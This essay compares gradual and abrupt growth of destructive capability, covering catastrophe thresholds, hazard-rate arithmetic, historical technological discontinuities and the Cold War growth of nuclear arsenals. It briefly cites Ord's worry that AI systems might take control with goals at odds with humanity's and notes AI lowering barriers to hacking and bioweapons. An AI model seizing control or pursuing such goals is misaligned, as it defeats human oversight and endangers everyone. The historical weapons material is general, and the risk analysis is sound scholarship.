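# Gradual and abrupt growth of destructive capability, and what each means for catastrophic risk

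## What it means for a technology to become able to cause a catastrophe

Technologies that can do harm on the scale of a whole civilization reach that point at very different speeds. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked forty-one years later, at about 70,000 according to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The destructive capability of a new weapon, a laboratory technique or an AI system might one day grow by a similar amount in two years. It isn't obvious which is worse. A danger that grows over forty years gives governments more time to notice it, argue about it, sign treaties and build defences than one that grows over two, but people also have to live with it for longer while it grows.

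In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts two existing dangers. Nuclear weapons came from an unpredictable scientific breakthrough, while climate change comes from centuries of scaling up old technologies. Ord expects the next threats, from biotechnology and AI, to be more like nuclear weapons, arising from sudden breakthroughs in the hands of a few actors.

Even nuclear weapons look sudden or slow depending on the measure. Ord calls them a "discontinuous change in human power" because the Hiroshima bomb did as much damage as thousands of ordinary bombs, and he dates humanity's power to destroy itself from the first detonation. But the handful of bombs in 1945 could not have devastated civilization, and the arsenals that could took years to build. Dating the arrival of a danger therefore requires specifying which catastrophe is meant and who could cause it.

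### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or breaks civilization for a decade or more. Researchers set different thresholds. Bostrom's is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts longer than ten years. In a world of just over eight billion people, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths, far more than a nuclear bomb on a single city would cause.

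An existential catastrophe is worse. It means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Ord includes a collapse so complete that people could never rebuild. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he added a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes global power and nobody can ever escape it. A dark age that people eventually recovered from would not count, however terrible.

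These definitions differ enough to cause confusion, because people who quote very different probabilities may not disagree. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war at between 10% and 50%. He warns against reading this as the chance that humanity would have ended, since it is far from certain that such a war would have done that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord's book for a figure of about 1 in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

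Bostrom chose the lower bar because he wants to know when a danger would justify drastic countermeasures, such as mass surveillance or much stronger global governance, and he thinks a disaster well short of extinction would be enough. The lower bar is probably also more useful for questions about how quickly a danger grows. Any technology that could kill everyone could also kill 15% of people, so a slowly growing danger would pass Bostrom's bar first and might take years to reach the higher one, while an abrupt one could pass both at once.

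### Who is able to do it

People often say that humanity can now destroy itself. That might mean that a superpower could do it by going to war, that a small group could do it in a rented laboratory, or that somebody could do it by mistake. A treaty that reduces one of these risks may do nothing about another.

Destructive capability here means the harm that a given actor could cause with a technology, using a given amount of money, skill and time. A capability threshold is the level at which a stated kind of catastrophe becomes possible for a stated kind of actor. Bostrom describes two imaginary cases that require the same effort, a year's work by five semi-skilled people, but differ in the harm each success causes. If the work produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive in a world where anybody could do this, and civilization might well cope. If it produces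 a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple, cheap set of instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen suspects that people will eventually find some, but admits that this rests more on a physicist's intuition about how much remains hidden in nature than on any argument he can write down. He also points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings, so the threshold for catastrophe can move even if the technology doesn't change. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that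 is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a working missile shield already exists.

Nuclear weapons gave two superpowers the ability to cause a catastrophe, but as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever built one. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Nine states have managed it. Some private groups have wanted such weapons, though. Bostrom notes that both Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would lower the barriers for such groups.

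The risk from a civilization-ending weapon depends heavily on how many actors hold it. Suppose that one actor in a million would use such a weapon even if doing so ruined them. (Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual".) The chance that nine holders include even one such actor is about 1 in 110,000, while ten million holders would include about ten. The worry with nine holders is instead that circumstances might give them ordinary motives to use the weapon, such as the fear that a rival is about to strike first.

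### Deliberate use and accidents

Deliberate use is the most familiar way for a technology to cause a catastrophe. Someone with the means either wants the harm or accepts it to achieve something else, such as winning a war.

An accident is a catastrophe that nobody intended. It can still involve weapons that people built on purpose, as when a false alarm leads one side to launch its missiles. Weapons can also behave in ways their designers didn't expect. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would take part in the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The test was nowhere near a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but some of the world's best physicists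 had made a serious error in their own field.

Other accidents involve no weapon. Ord worries about engineered pathogens escaping from legitimate research, and Nielsen describes scientists who unintentionally made mousepox lethal. AI belongs here too, at least partly, because the machines that Ord fears might take control could have goals at odds with ours even if nobody built them to do harm. Some people have also asked whether a particle accelerator could set off a reaction that converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists who studied the question found the chance negligible. Bostrom replies that their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did, and that this is far more likely than bad luck.

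It can be hard to separate deliberate use from accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ending all life, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. The disaster would have been an accident by the plain definition, since nobody would have wanted it, but the leaders would have known the odds. To avoid the gamble, the two sides would have needed some way to trust each other to wait. Bostrom therefore groups this case with arms races, and keeps a separate category for disasters in which everyone would have gone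 ahead even with perfect coordination, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risk.

### The hazard rate

A slow danger and a fast one are easier to compare if we can add up the risk from each over time. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses it for human-made existential catastrophes, but it works for any kind of catastrophe.

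If the hazard in some year is a small number h, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − h, which is very nearly exp(−h). The chance of getting through many years is the product of the yearly chances, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. So the chance P of at least one catastrophe over n years is

P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

If the hazard is 0.1% a year for a century, the yearly hazards add up to 0.1, and P, the probability of a catastrophe in that century, is about 9.5%. At 1% a year they add up to 1, but P is about 63% rather than 100%, because some of the later risk applies to cases where the catastrophe has already happened.

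Only the sum enters the formula. Two histories that feel nothing alike to the people living through them can carry exactly the same total risk:

| Hazard over a century | Sum of yearly hazards | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| Rises steadily from zero to 0.2% | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 2% a year for five years, then zero | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1% every year | 1 | about 63% |

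(Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "cumulative risk" for the sum itself, which can be larger than 1. Other writers often mean the probability.)

A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible only if the total hazard over all future time is finite, which roughly means that the world has to keep getting safer. Ord similarly considers the current level of risk unsustainable. His best guess is that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is one in six, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. If that risk persisted for ten centuries, humanity would have about a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

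The hazard is hard to estimate. Ord told Fitch that measuring the probability of a one-in-a-hundred event might take a thousand trials, and nobody can run a thousand trials of a civilization. The figures are therefore judgments. Averages can also mislead, since much of the nuclear danger of the 1960s may have fallen in a single week of October 1962. Modellers must then assume how the hazard changes over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an extinction risk that builds up gradually as AI makes the world richer. In one version the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by only a fixed amount each year. In another it rises towards a ceiling and levels off. The choice greatly affects the total risk, and there is little evidence to base it on.

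### State risk and transition risk

The distinction between "state risk" and "step risk" appears to originate in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes a few earlier mentions. Ord adopted the distinction in *The Precipice* and renamed step risk "transition risk".

A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Asteroids are the standard example, since the chance that a large one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029.

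A transition risk arises once, during a change from one condition to another. Its size does not in general depend on how long the change takes. The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the two to the choices of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that grows and accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but adds many years of life if it succeeds. On a hazard curve, the untreated disease appears as a long rising slope and the surgery as a spike.

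The same technology can carry both transition risk and state risk. Any chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere was a transition risk, which the world took once, in July 1945. The chance that somebody launches nuclear missiles is a state risk, and it has recurred every year since the missiles were built. Moving slowly through a dangerous period adds years of state risk, while moving quickly might raise transition risk, lower it or make no difference.

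Whether a fast crossing is more dangerous than a slow one therefore depends on questions that can't be answered from the definitions. How fast does a capability have to grow before society can't keep up, and did nuclear arsenals grow that fast? What happens when mass killing takes fewer resources, and do accidents become more likely as catastrophe takes less deliberate effort? Some dangers build up from many small harms with no single culprit, and these may work differently. Do smaller disasters tend to come first, and does anybody act on them when they do? For AI, have dangerous abilities arrived gradually so far, and would that continue once AI systems do most of the research that produces the next ones?

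## When a rise in destructive capability counts as gradual or abrupt

Whether a technology became dangerous suddenly depends partly on what we measure, as with the atomic bomb, and partly on what we mean by "suddenly". A capability can jump far above its previous trend. It can grow smoothly, but so fast that the whole rise takes only a few years. Or it can grow slowly and have little effect until it passes some threshold, when its effects arrive all at once.

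People often conflate these, although evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For instance, even if jumps turned out to be rare, smooth growth could still be too fast for any government to keep up with.

### How often technologies jump off their trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for jumps in the history of other technologies to get a baseline for judging whether AI was likely to advance in sudden leaps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped through social media, personal contacts, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. It then looked for historical data on related measures. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge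 spans to deaths from syphilis.

The researchers measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of past progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now raises it to 800. That is 200 units, or a hundred years of progress, in five years, so the device counts as a 95-year discontinuity. For trends that curved upward, the researchers generally extrapolated an exponential instead of a straight line. They ignored discontinuities of less than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". A point above a noisy or sparse trend isn't very surprising, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established pattern, and called it "robust" if it did.

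Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them one by one:

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
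| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 (payloads) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
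| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature for a superconductor | 140 |

The totals on AI Impacts' pages look inconsistent at first, mostly because one event can cause a jump in several trends. The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the ten in the table account for the 14 large robust jumps, since the pyramid counts in three height trends, the Great Eastern in two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight in both passenger and military travel. Of the other 53 events, Grace lists five as robust but smaller. The remaining 48 were not robust, though some were over a century on paper. (Grace also mentions 37 trends in her introduction and 38 in her summary. The main page has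 38.)

Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had at least one jump of any kind, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was large and robust. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, they treat these shares as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even this bound is a bit uncertain, because they examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selected sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The author mostly read the Wikipedia entries and used their own judgment, and counted 12 technologies (24%) with "big" discontinuities. They guessed that a third of those, or four (8%), would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 and found a discontinuity in three, while the author had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps. Quick judgments like these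 probably overestimate the number of discontinuities, so the discount seems reasonable.

Some researchers doubt that jumps happen. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) cites evidence that performance in every technological domain improves exponentially over the long run, and concludes that nobody has demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity. In a fast-moving field, an apparent jump may just reflect missing intermediate data points. That could account for a fivefold improvement, but not for the atomic bomb, which improved on the best earlier explosive by a factor of about two thousand.

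The disagreement is partly about the timescale on which people measure progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to track the leading edge of 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a substantial advance whenever the leading products beat the previous record by more than about 26%. Nearly 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain made up 79% of the total improvement on average. That share is partly a result of the method, which includes only windows that start with a large step. Still, progress that looks smooth over decades can turn out to be a series of steps when measured year by year, although these steps are far smaller than the jumps AI Impacts was looking for.

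### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Measuring a jump in years of past progress shows how surprising it was given the technology's history, not how much power it added. If a technology already doubles in power every year, a sudden thousandfold leap amounts to only ten years of progress. In a slow field, a modest gain can amount to centuries. The 1987 superconductor counted as a 140-year jump because it worked at about 90 degrees above absolute zero, when the record a year or so earlier had been about 30.

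Whether a rise counts as abrupt also depends on which curve researchers extrapolate. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the period were growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

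Whether a rise counts as abrupt also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was revolutionary for a short message, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. When AI Impacts (2015) sorted its trends by type, 81% of those about product features, such as the size of a ship, had at least one jump, compared with 50% for technical features and 33% for rough measures of what a product is for. The last group had only six trends, so its exact percentage is unreliable.

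*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) gives a reason to expect such a pattern. People search hard for improvements in the things they care about, and they can usually find plenty of small ones. If a project would be a bargain this year, somebody would probably have done it last year, when it was already a good deal. On this view, nothing should become hugely cost-effective overnight. Grace admits that the atomic bomb doesn't fit this argument well, because a few years before it existed, even physicists mostly thought it impossible, so nobody had considered the project and turned it down.

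### The atomic bomb by weight and by price

Explosives are commonly compared by the weight of TNT that would do the same job. Over about a thousand years, one kilogram of the best available explosive went from matching roughly half a kilogram of TNT to matching two. The Nagasaki bomb matched about 4,500 kilograms of TNT for each kilogram of its weight. The rise from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings, and reaching 4,500 took eleven more, which would have needed five or six thousand years at the old pace. Using fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. Other reasonable choices of trend still give more than 3,000 years.

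Physics seems to explain most of this. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. She argues that because a nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass of material, engineers could not have started with weak nuclear bombs and gradually improved them. A commenter objected that very small nuclear weapons exist, including the American Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. But a weapon with a small total yield can still release a lot of energy per kilogram, and none of these small weapons came before the first full-sized bomb.

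Measured by cost, however, the atomic bomb brought no clear progress in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, against $10,500 for TNT itself, both in 2014 dollars. The first figure covers only the cost of making one more bomb once the factories existed. Spreading the cost of the research and factories over the nine bombs that the United States had built by 1946 brings the average to about $111,000 per ton.

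The data behind these prices are flimsy, though. The marginal cost comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral, just before take-off, that the bomb had cost "about $25 million". The price of TNT, 44 cents a pound, comes from a congressional hearing in 1918. *Women of the 'Powder Plant'* (Baxter 2021), a history of a wartime munitions plant in Tennessee, gives a price of 15 cents a pound around the start of the Second World War. By August 1945 the plant was making Composition B, a stronger explosive, for 10 cents a pound. Without adjusting for inflation, Fat Man cost about $1,250 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT at 15 cents a pound cost $300 a ton and Composition B cost $200. Nuclear explosive power would then be four to six times as expensive as conventional explosive power, rather than 1.6 times.

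Other errors push the opposite way. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear price includes more of the weapon. The estimates are also inconsistent. Grace gave her $25 million bomb a yield of 200 kilotons, ten times the figure that AI Impacts used later. The average cost also depends heavily on how many bombs the total is divided among. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* counts only the first four devices and gets $5 billion each in inflation-adjusted dollars. About all we can conclude is that early nuclear weapons were not dramatically cheap per unit of energy. Later ones may have been. AI Impacts estimates a cost of about $400 per ton for a 2013 American plan to build 3,000 warheads, though the estimate is very rough and some of those warheads may have been refurbished.

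Price per ton is also arguably the wrong measure. An aircraft can carry only so much weight, so energy per kilogram largely determined how much damage one plane could do. Grace accepts that the full cost of an attack may have changed more abruptly than the cost of the explosive, because one nuclear bomb needs one plane and crew, while an attack with small bombs needs many planes and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. General Arnold, the wartime head of the American air forces, made the same point in 1946. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, he argued that with $200 million worth of atomic bombs, the B-29 bombers could have done in a single day everything they had done to Japan, and he thought destruction from the air had become "too cheap and easy".

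Arnold's measure, the total cost of destroying a city, is the closest of the three to destructive capability as defined earlier. By this measure, destructive capability probably did jump in 1945 for the one country that had the bomb, though nobody seems to have good enough numbers to say by how much.

### Fast growth without a jump

A capability can rise extremely quickly without leaving its trend. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours. The growth rate stays the same throughout, but by the time anyone notices the colony, most of the time to act has passed.

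The intensity of the brightest artificial light sources rose by around half a percent a year before the 1940s. Over the following 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers, it rose by an average of about 90% a year, or a hundredfold roughly every seven years. The growth rate changed suddenly, but after that a forecaster could have predicted the growth with a fairly regular curve, even though the technology became unrecognizable within a decade or two.

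Land speed records also began to improve faster around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, going from gains of about 1.8 miles per hour each year to 164. No single record was a ten-year discontinuity when measured against the whole history of records, because they came so close together that none was far above the speed expected by its date.

Jumps and changes of pace seem to go together. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, and a forecast that assumes the old pace will resume could be badly wrong.

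### Gradual causes with sudden effects

In a nuclear chain reaction, a small, smooth change can have a huge effect. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation. After n generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of kⁿ.

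Suppose we start with a thousand neutrons. If k is 0.99, an average of less than one will be left after a thousand generations. If k is 1.01, there will be about 21 million. Individual neutrons behave the same way in both cases, and a little extra uranium can move k from just below 1 to just above it.

Someone who measured k would see that the threshold was approaching, while someone who only watched for explosions would see nothing until k passed 1. When k is below 1, each starting neutron produces a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999.

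Some of the jumps in AI Impacts' list have the same structure. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. It could not cross an ocean, so it did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Over the next sixteen years, planes became faster and could fly farther. When they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles that a direct crossing required, a single flight raised the record speed about fourfold.

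The intercontinental missile was even more predictable. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who compared the trends for rockets and planes could have forecast that speeds would jump once rockets had the range. A sudden effect can therefore be predicted if someone is tracking the right quantity.

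Tasks with many steps have a threshold too, though a less sharp one. If an attack requires 20 steps and every one has to work, an attacker who succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the whole attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. Tests of the individual steps would therefore show a moderate improvement from 80% to 99%, while the number of completed attacks would rise abruptly from very few to many.

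This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that the attacker gets only one try at each, and both assumptions are doubtful. If the attacker can notice a failure and retry that step once, 80% per step becomes 96%, and the chance of finishing rises from 1% to 44%. A single gap in the attacker's knowledge might also cause several steps to fail, which would make the rise less steep. Even a fast rise takes time. If the failure rate per step started at 20% and halved every year, the chance of finishing would go from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% over four years.

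Chains of this kind can also limit the effect of sudden progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper about the risks of highly capable AI, argues that a large jump in one part of a problem will often not cause a jump overall, because the remaining parts become the bottleneck. This seems right when several parts are missing, but when only one is missing, a jump in that part causes a jump overall. An attacker who is 99% reliable at 19 steps but manages the last only 5% of the time will finish about 4% of attacks. Raising that last step to 99% raises the overall success rate to about 82%. The effect of a breakthrough in a single skill therefore depends on what else the attacker can already do.

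### Comparing the speed of a crossing with the response lag

Growth that looks gradual on a graph may still leave people too little time to protect themselves. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* complained that, with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, somebody can make almost anything look continuous, even the coronavirus pandemic, because case numbers form a smooth curve. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups, given how those groups make decisions. For example, the arrival of European ships must have seemed sudden to the Aztecs, even if shipbuilders had improved them gradually.

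For catastrophic risk, it seems useful to compare how fast a destructive capability crosses a threshold with the response lag, the time between a new danger appearing and working defences against it. The crossing is gradual if society can notice and respond before the capability passes the threshold, and abrupt if it can't. This classification doesn't depend on whether the graph of capability is smooth or has a jump.

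For smooth exponential growth, the time available is easy to work out. If a capability doubles every d years, and the danger first becomes visible when the capability is a fraction f of the way to the threshold, then society has d × log₂(1/f) years:

| Doubling time | Visible at 1% of the threshold | Visible at 10% | Visible at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 6 months |
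| 1 year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 33 years | 17 years | 5 years |

Suppose the response lag is ten years and a capability doubles every five. Its rise counts as gradual if the danger becomes visible at 10% of the threshold, but abrupt if it becomes visible only at 50%. Seeing the danger at 1% instead of 10% adds as much time as halving the growth rate. If the capability jumps past the threshold, the only warning is whatever came before the jump. That could have been several years for intercontinental missiles and was probably none for the Paris Gun.

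The main weakness of this test is that nobody knows the response lag in advance. The lag also varies with the defence, because people can usually fix a software flaw much faster than they can negotiate a treaty. Some dangers may have no working defence, and for those even a very slow crossing counts as abrupt.

Whether the first atomic bombs count as a gradual or an abrupt rise depends on who was supposed to respond. Physicists mostly began to think such weapons were plausible around 1939, six years before Hiroshima. Because of wartime secrecy, almost nobody outside the bomb projects could use those years to prepare. The growth of nuclear arsenals after 1945 was much slower, and governments knew about it.

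## How nuclear arsenals grew into a threat to civilization

Weapons grew deadlier for more than two thousand years before 1945 without putting civilization at risk. Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer turned military historian, tried to measure this increase. His research group, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, covered the period from the 4th century BC to the Korean War in a study for the US Army, *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). Lethality here means a weapon's capacity to kill people or disable equipment in a given period, allowing for its range, rate of fire, accuracy, radius of effect and mobility. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy's Definitions of Lethality* (2019), the group built a theoretical index to compare weapons with each other and an operational index to compare them across history.

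The historical comparison needed its own index because armies adapted to better weapons by spreading out. Dupuy estimated that an army of 100,000 occupied about one square kilometre in antiquity and nearly 3,000 in the Second World War. As a result, much of the extra killing power fell on empty ground. Destructive capability grew slowly enough for armies to adjust.

The scores are rough. The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2018) explains that this kind of modelling relies on military judgment, and that Dupuy's group had to devise its own scores because other organizations had documented theirs so poorly. The index also describes battlefields, where soldiers can spread out in a way that the residents of a city can't.

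### Tokyo and Hiroshima

On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American B-29 bombers dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The fires burned about 16 square miles and killed about 100,000 people. Five months later, a single B-29 destroyed nearly five square miles of Hiroshima with one bomb, and the death toll was of the same order of magnitude. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) gives 15 kilotons as the best current estimate of that bomb's yield, although published estimates range from 6 to 23 kilotons.

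The United States could already destroy cities from the air, but the atomic bomb let it do so with far fewer aircraft. American investigators estimated after the war that matching the damage at Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have required about 220 B-29s.

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima was equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. The firebombing of Tokyo destroyed three times as much ground with a much smaller weight of bombs, because the bombs only had to start the fires and the city supplied the fuel. Fire also did much of the harm at Hiroshima. Frankel and colleagues note that the planners expected massive blast damage, but nobody predicted the firestorm or the black rain of radioactive soot that fell far from the explosion. Investigators later attributed most of the casualties in Japan to burns.

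Throughout the Cold War, American planners based their damage calculations on blast. They left out fire because it was hard to quantify, whereas blast depends on fewer details of the target. Less than 0.5% of US spending on nuclear weapons went to research on their effects, of any kind. The military was therefore poorly placed to notice an effect that depended on how much of a city burned.

### From nine bombs to seventy thousand

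In September 1945, American air force planners listed 66 Soviet cities and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to put them out of action. Business Insider's *In 1945, The Pentagon Estimated That 204 Atomic Bombs Could Destroy* reports an estimate of 204, with more needed in practice because the planners expected to lose some bombers on the way. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 300 in 1950, so it took four or five years to reach 204.

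Even then, the direct effects of a one-sided attack would not have amounted to a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because the Soviet Union had about 7% of the world's people and his threshold is 15%.

Thermonuclear weapons changed the scale of nuclear destruction. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy hydrogen. A few weeks after President Truman ordered work on it, four scientists discussed the plan on American radio. In the transcript, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), the physicist Hans Bethe points out that once you can ignite such a bomb, a big one is probably as easy to make as a small one. The only limit is how much heavy hydrogen an aircraft can carry.

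Bethe considered a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the existing ones. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so this bomb would have ten times the blast radius and destroy a hundred times the area, enough to destroy greater New York. The physicist Frederick Seitz added that flash burns, which had reached about two-thirds of a mile at Hiroshima, would reach 20 miles. The area exposed to burns would therefore grow about 900-fold. Larger bombs extend the range of heat much more than the range of blast, which made the military's neglect of fire more serious.

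Four years later, the Castle Bravo test produced a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The American stockpile then grew extraordinarily fast. The government has since declassified its total yield for each year:

| Year | Warheads worldwide | Total American yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.2 megatons |
| 1950 | about 300 | 10 megatons |
| 1955 | about 2,600 | 2,900 megatons |
| 1960 | about 20,000 | 20,500 megatons |

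Between 1950 and 1960, the number of American warheads rose about 60-fold and their total yield about 2,000-fold. By Bethe's rule, the area their blast could destroy rose no more than about 650-fold. Growth was fast by all of these measures. The number of warheads worldwide doubled roughly every 20 months during the 1950s, and total American yield rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to about 17,500 in 1957.

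Warhead counts overstate what either side could do in those years, since a bomber needed many hours to reach its target and the defenders might shoot it down. Intercontinental missiles, which both superpowers were deploying by the early 1960s, cut the journey to about half an hour, and neither side had a reliable way to stop them. Missiles mattered most to the Soviet Union, which until then had few ways of reaching American cities.

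Growth slowed after 1960, and the world total took 26 years to rise from about 20,000 weapons to its peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The total yield of the American arsenal peaked much earlier, because more accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads. Frankel and colleagues cite an estimate of at most 1,430 megatons for the American operational arsenal in 2007.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, about 130 more than a year earlier, and at least 2,100 were on high alert. The total number of warheads still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they have already retired. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber dismantled ones.

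### Early claims that somebody could kill everyone

In 1945, the year the first nuclear weapons were built, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory estimated that between 10 and 100 hydrogen bombs, which they called "Supers", would put the human race in peril, according to a document described in Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take*. Gizmodo's *In 1945, Scientists Calculated How Many Nukes Could Destroy The World* adds that the scientists were worried about radioactivity in the atmosphere. The estimate was far too low for bombs of the size that states later built, since the superpowers tested well over a hundred thermonuclear weapons between them.

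In a 1950 broadcast, the physicist Leo Szilard described how somebody could deliberately kill everyone on Earth with a hydrogen bomb. The bomb releases many neutrons, and most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons. If the builders surrounded the bomb with an element whose radioactive form lasts about five years, the radioactive dust would have time to travel around the whole Earth and settle before its radioactivity faded. Szilard calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everybody.

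Harrison Brown, the chemist who chaired the discussion, concluded that killing everyone would be easier than killing only some people, and Szilard agreed. Long-lived radioactive dust spreads everywhere on its own. Killing one country's population would take far fewer bombs, but the attacker would have to get the radioactive material to that country and keep it there, which might mean relying on unpredictable winds.

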